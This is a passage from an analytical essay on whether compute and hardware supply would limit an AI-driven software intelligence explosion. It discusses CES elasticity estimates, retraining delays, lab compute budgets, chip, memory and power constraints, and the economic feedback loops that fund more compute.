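There are too few observations to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but one check lowers the estimate for compute from 2.58 to 0.89. An estimate below one means that labour and compute are complements rather than substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The data support only the conclusion that hardware is likely to limit progress if researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models, and may not if they can learn enough from small experiments.

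### Making do with the same machines

Davidson's best counterargument is that more efficient software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever *ρ* is, so the ceiling disappears.

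A sceptic can answer that a company learns the most from experiments on models nearly as good as its best. When a better method lets those experiments use less compute, the best model also takes less compute to train, and the company uses the compute it saves to train a better one. The next experiments then have to be larger, so the company can't run any more of them than before.

Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer frontier-sized experiments over the past ten years, yet algorithms kept improving. Recent growth rates support the first point. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips only about 3.3-fold, so the number of frontier-sized experiments that all those chips could run falls by about a third each year. Continued progress despite this decline is good evidence that algorithms can improve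 without a constant number of such experiments, but weaker evidence about what would happen on fixed hardware, because total compute was growing the whole time.

AIs could also run smaller experiments. If results at a thousandth of full size carry over to full size, a laboratory can test a thousand times as many ideas. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this works only partly. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute, so a single small test would have understated it. Tests at several small sizes would have shown the trend, though not the breakdowns that happen only in large training runs.

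Better researchers also waste fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ones and stop the failures early. Economists' estimates of *ρ* leave this out, since they measure the effect of having more workers rather than cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Their median guess was six times. The gain from choosing better has a limit. If one experiment in twenty now leads to an improvement, perfect choices would produce twenty times as many improvements, and any further gain would have to come from ideas that achieve more per experiment.

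Some ways of improving AI need few large experiments, such as writing better software to organise how a finished model works. Davidson points out that a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion only if it blocked every way of improving AI. But the ways that remain may bring only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues list as evidence against acceleration the possibility that AI agents working alone on algorithms may soon run out of improvements.

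Davidson also doubts that economists' estimates apply to an explosion. They often use data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. Estimates of *ρ* over longer periods are closer to 0, possibly because companies eventually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks instead of years. These are good reasons to distrust a *ρ* of −0.4, but nobody has tested a *ρ* of 0 over such a large increase in labour either.

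His own best guess is that *ρ* lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds low ceilings implausible. He can't believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold. But this is an intuition about the question in dispute, and he grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

By the formula, a thousand times as much labour makes progress 10 times as fast if *ρ* is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0. This threefold gap doesn't support Davidson's argument that the exact value within his range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Still, his conclusion is moderate. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

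### Testing it directly

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have got most of what they can on this question from theory and existing data, and would learn more from experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each researcher discovers. They also want to test how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Few organisations could run this test at full scale, because it takes enough compute to train a leading model.

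Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both staff and compute, but admit this would be expensive. Replacing the human staff with AI agents could make it cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

The managers' answers would help to estimate the weights in the CES formula. If *ρ* is 0, doubling labour speeds up research by 41% when the weights are equal and by 26% when compute has a weight of two-thirds. But the answers would be almost no help in estimating *ρ*, because no manager can guess the speedup precisely enough. With equal weights, doubling labour speeds up research by 41% if *ρ* is 0, 40% if it is −0.2 and 38% if it is −0.4.

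Larger changes would have effects that are easier to measure, and cutting a team's compute costs less than hiring people. With equal weights on compute and labor, a team that lost 99% of its compute would keep 10% of its output if *ρ* is 0, 6% if it is −0.2 and 4% if it is −0.4. A company could measure these differences if it compared enough teams for long enough.

### Waiting for new models to train

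Even a company with all the hardware it wants has to wait for its experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes. The longest wait is usually for a new model to train, which takes about three months.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated how much retraining would delay such an explosion. He started from a rough estimate that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the overall pace, an AI company must also halve its training time, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency. The pace would then double after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration would take about 20% longer.

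This assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. If AIs take over research suddenly while training still takes months, the delay is much longer. The table shows how long software takes to become infinite in Davidson's simple simulations of that case.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
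|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take 2 to 3.5 times as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have become shorter by then or companies can greatly improve finished models without retraining them.

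### How laboratories divide their compute

AI companies already spend most of their research compute on work other than training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had published accounts in order to sell shares.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
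|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest also paid for generating training data and for models the companies never released, so not all of it went to experiments. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't.

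By these figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final training runs, but Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much compute as training. The two ratios are probably based on different definitions of training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect their estimates of the elasticity, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the true ratio stayed constant.

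Anthropic's filing to sell shares gives more recent figures. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It used $2.38 billion of this (27%) to serve paying customers and at most $640 million (7%) to provide free access. At least $5.93 billion (66%) went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, up from about 50% a year earlier.

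Anthropic also reported that customers wanted more compute than it had. It still kept two-thirds of it for itself, so its managers must believe that research badly needs compute. This supports giving compute a large weight in the CES formula, but it doesn't show whether *ρ* is negative, because a company might spend just as large a share on compute if *ρ* were 0.

Companies use some of the compute they keep for themselves to run AI researchers, and that compute counts as labour in the formula. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute running the company's coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. If the number of chips is fixed, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. OpenAI has been able to expand both because it keeps buying more compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the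 company's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

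## How fast the supply of hardware can grow

OpenAI can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once only if it can buy more chips. If hardware is the main limit on a self-improving AI, its rate of improvement depends on how fast the chip and power industries can expand.

Epoch AI measures the world's AI hardware in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip counts as 2.3 H100s if it does 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total of a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The capacity they add each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically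 significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will reach about 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million at the end of 2027. AI 2027, published in 2025, forecast 100 million by then, so hardware is on track to be somewhat ahead of a scenario that many readers thought extreme.

### Factories

The slowest step is new manufacturing. Nearly all leading AI chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other companies. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Focus Taiwan reported in April that he had said a factory alone takes two to three years to build and another one or two to begin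 mass production. So most of the chips sold in 2028 will come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

Existing chip factories have little spare capacity. S&P Global (2026) reports that TSMC used 96.6% of its capacity in the second quarter. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on TSMC's October call, states that the company raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and has nearly 25 construction projects under way. One of these, an additional 3-nanometre factory, should start production in the first half of 2028. Analysts expect TSMC to invest $75–90 billion in 2027.

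TSMC still builds less than its customers ask for. Wei said he believed every customer was telling the truth about demand, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth". A factory takes years to pay for itself, and its owner bears the loss if the boom ends before then.

For now, these long delays matter less than they seem to, because AI chips use only a small part of the advanced factories' output. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips took about 12% of the world's advanced logic chips in 2025. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment took much of the rest. AI companies could in principle use eight times as much without any new factories, if they outbid everyone else. TSMC is also converting equipment from its older 5-nanometre process to the 3-nanometre process that Nvidia's next chips will use.

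The factories in turn need machines that print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. TSMC said in July that it orders equipment well in advance and foresaw no bottleneck in its supply.

### Memory and packaging

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it working, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The same four designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, so they could get little more by outbidding other buyers.

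Packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's monthly packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips) at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. As packaging eased, memory became the tightest constraint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reported in May that all three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had effectively sold out, and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

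The shortage has spread well beyond AI, because the same companies make memory for phones, cars and games consoles. It has also been very profitable for the memory makers. Wei joked in July that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86%, when TSMC's own was about 68%.

Packaging is still a problem, too. On the same call, Wei called TSMC's packaging capacity "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Memory and packaging therefore both limit output in the second half of 2026, and Epoch AI expects the supply of advanced logic chips to tighten over the next few years. These shortages have slowed growth, but new AI capacity still grew 2.5-fold a year during the two years when first packaging and then memory ran short.

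### Power, buildings and money

A leading AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips do, because cooling and other equipment also use power. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

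A rough calculation gives the power that this year's new chips need:

1. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data centres and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each.
2. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so new ones need about 0.8 kilowatts.
3. If chip designers sell 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as the recent trend implies, those chips will need about 26 GW.

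The Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for 1.1 GW, according to Epoch AI. At that price, 26 GW would cost about $830 billion. This fits Epoch AI's separate estimate that global spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year.

Data centers can be built much faster than chip factories. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and doubled that in less than six months. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected a system that would need 9 GW, about eight times the power capacity of the New Carlisle site. That is three doublings, which would take two and a half years at the recent rate.

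The supply of electricity is harder to speed up. A new grid connection or power station can take several years, so some developers, including xAI, have put gas turbines next to their data centres. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, at least five times what it had at the end of 2025.

Chips still seem to be scarcer than data centres ready to run them. TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. Wei said in July that the gap between demand and supply was very big. But some sites are late, as Microsoft's trouble with its outside suppliers showed. If memory and packaging catch up in 2028, power is an obvious candidate for the next shortage.

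### A year of chips and a year of better algorithms

Hardware is only one of the things that improve each year. By the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold. If that stock triples again and the software doesn't improve, developers will have 60 million. If the stock stays the same but training methods become three times as efficient, the original 20 million can do what 60 million did before. With both improvements, developers' chips can do the work of 180 million.

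The result depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. The table shows how many million H100-equivalents the chips of 2025 would equal after one year of such progress, using estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected and a lower one by Gundlach and colleagues. The last column uses a logarithmic scale.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | More chips only | Better algorithms only | Both | Algorithms' share of the gain |
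|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 60 | 42 | 126 | 40% |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues) | 60 | 60 | 180 | 50% |
| 3.5× (Whitfill and colleagues) | 60 | 70 | 210 | 53% |
| 10× (Ho's own best guess in 2026) | 60 | 200 | 600 | 68% |

By most of these estimates, a year of new chips contributes about as much as a year of better algorithms. The chips cost the industry far more, at several hundred billion dollars, but they are also more dependable. Extra chips can run any program, whereas a better training method may help with only one kind of model. Some of the algorithmic gains in the table also might not have happened without larger machines to find and use them on.

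The table may also understate what the hardware contributes. It counts only arithmetic, but running an AI agent also depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### AI that designs chips and AI that builds them

So far people have done most of the work of expanding the hardware. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe what might happen if AI took it over, in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Besides the software feedback loop, they distinguish two that involve hardware:

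- In the *chip technology* loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The same factories then produce better chips, which run more and better AI researchers.
- In the *chip production* loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. More factories make more chips, which run more AIs and help to design better robots.

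They expect AI to automate software research first, chip research second and chip production last. Chip research is harder to automate than software research because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside a few companies, and because experiments must be done physically. The delays also get longer in that order. Better chip technology takes many months to reach the factories and then to fill a useful number of data centres, and new factories take years to build.

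| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in each cycle | Many months | Years |
| Chance that progress would accelerate by itself | 65% | 80% |
| Room for improvement | 100-fold with current designs, a million-fold in all | 100,000-fold on Earth, then a billion-fold more with the sun's whole output |

The chances apply only if regulation, war and similar human obstacles don't interfere. The figure for production is higher because, if robots can build everything that goes into a robot, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which new ones are built. The number of robots then grows exponentially, or faster than exponentially if the robots themselves improve. Raw materials could become scarce, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

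The million-fold limit for chip technology comes from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. If efficiency keeps improving at the recent 40% a year, chips would take about 14 years to become 100 times as efficient and 41 years to become a million times as efficient. If AI's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, its power use is growing about 1.8-fold a year, and a 100,000-fold increase would take 20 years. So physical limits are too far off to matter much for the coming decade unless the loops speed up a great deal, and the delays matter sooner.

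"Many months" is realistic for only some kinds of chip research. A factory can often start printing a new design right away. A better ASML machine has to be built and installed first, and a whole new process takes Wei's five to seven years, although some of that time is research that AI might shorten. The gains from each new process are also modest. TSMC's next process, A14, should enter volume production in 2028. It will make chips 10 to 15% faster than the current 2-nanometre process at the same power, or cut their power use by 25 to 30% at the same speed.

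Another source of recent gains has nearly run out. Designers made AI chips faster partly by having them calculate with less precise numbers, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. They have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little to cut. An AI that designs chips would need other ideas even to maintain the present rate of progress, a doubling of computing power per dollar every two and a half years.

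Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find three outcomes fairly plausible. In the "gradual" one, neither better software nor better chip designs are enough to accelerate progress, so AI keeps improving at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until robots are building the factories. In the "bumpy" one, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst and then stalls until the hardware catches up. In the "rapid" one, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making hardware before progress noticeably slows. Hardware would be the main limit for years in the first two cases but only briefly in the third.

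### Earnings that buy more compute

An AI can get more chips without designing or building them, because its owner can buy more if people pay for its work. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company was reportedly about to raise its spending on compute from around $3 billion a quarter to $6 billion. So the amount of hardware an AI is given depends partly on how useful it already is.

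Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model of self-sustaining acceleration. Progress speeds up by itself if the strengths of three channels add up to more than one:

1. Better AI improves algorithms, which produce better AI.
2. Better AI earns more money, which buys more compute and data for training.
3. Better AI earns more money, which buys more compute for research, and the research improves algorithms.

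The first channel, the software loop, had a strength of about 0.56 on their figures. They put no numbers on the other two, partly because they expect these to work more slowly, but a rough estimate is possible. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Over the same period, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, revenue grew 0.44 times as fast as effective compute, which gives the strength of the second channel. Compute makes up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research budget, so the third channel is about two-thirds as strong as the second, or 0.29.

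The total is about 1.3, which is above the threshold of one, although the software loop alone is well below it. This estimate is generous because it assumes that better models caused all the revenue growth. Some of the growth must have come from customers who were slow to try existing models. If better models account for less than about 60% of the growth, the total falls below one.

A bigger problem is that a company in the model can buy chips at a steady price. One company can get more chips by outbidding the others, but the whole industry can't when memory is sold out and new factories take years to build. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, so some of the extra money went to higher prices rather than more computing. Earnings still raise the hardware limit, but this takes years rather than months.

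Investors make the loop faster but less stable. AI companies pay for most of their compute with investors' money, so they can add hardware before the revenue arrives. But if investors lose confidence, the hardware supply could stop growing while the models are still improving.

### Why growth may slow

Much of the recent growth in leading developers' compute came from taking a larger share of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share will pass 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

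It will be hard to keep the total growing so fast. The next table compares two paths for the world's stock of chips, in millions of H100-equivalents, with the growth since the previous year in brackets. In the first, additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year. In the second, spending stays at its 2026 level, and additions grow only because chips get cheaper. Both ignore chips that wear out.

| End of year | Additions grow 2.5-fold a year | Spending stays flat after 2026 |
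|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 (2.7×) | 53 (2.7×) |
| 2027 | 137 (2.6×) | 97 (1.8×) |
| 2028 | 345 (2.5×) | 155 (1.6×) |
| 2029 | 866 (2.5×) | 232 (1.5×) |

On the first path, spending has to almost double every year. If it is about $1 trillion in 2026, it reaches nearly $7 trillion in 2029, or around 6% of world economic output. The big cloud companies that lead AI investment already spend most of their operating profits on it. Epoch AI concludes that compute can't keep growing at this rate unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

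Defenders of continued growth can cite demand for chips, which Wei expects to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, though he isn't sure it won't dip before then. TSMC is investing accordingly. But Wei's forecast is about how many chips customers will want, and is little evidence that they will be able to pay for them. A better reply is that revenue from AI may cover the cost. If AI agents do the work of many skilled employees, $7 trillion is a small part of what the world pays for labour. For that to happen, AI would have to earn far more than it does now, and within about three years.

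On the second path, the amount of hardware keeps growing for years even if spending stops rising, because the industry adds at least as much each year as it did the year before. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect AI progress to hit a "wall" in 2029.

### What a slowdown would do to progress

The effect of slower compute growth depends on whether algorithmic progress would slow too. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that it would, but their estimates are also consistent with algorithms continuing to improve 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute. The table shows how long AI's time horizon would take to double in each case.

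| Yearly growth of compute | If algorithms keep their pace | If algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1× (the past trend) | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2× | 10 months | 14 months |
| 1.5× (flat spending, 2029) | 11 months | 24 months |

On the past trend, AI's time horizon would grow from 16 hours to a month of work in two years. With compute growing 1.5-fold a year, that would take a little over three years if algorithms keep improving at their past pace, and almost seven if they don't.

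Recent experience gives some support to each case. Models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, but researchers had more and more compute for experiments during that time.

The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its size. The AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI to take over programming at a leading company in 2028, a year or two before the money is likely to run short. If he is right, the slowdown will come when AIs are doing much of the research, and they may make up for scarce chips with better software. If AI is still some way from taking over programming in 2029, slower hardware growth will delay it further, and forecasts that extend the trend of the early 2020s will be several years too early.
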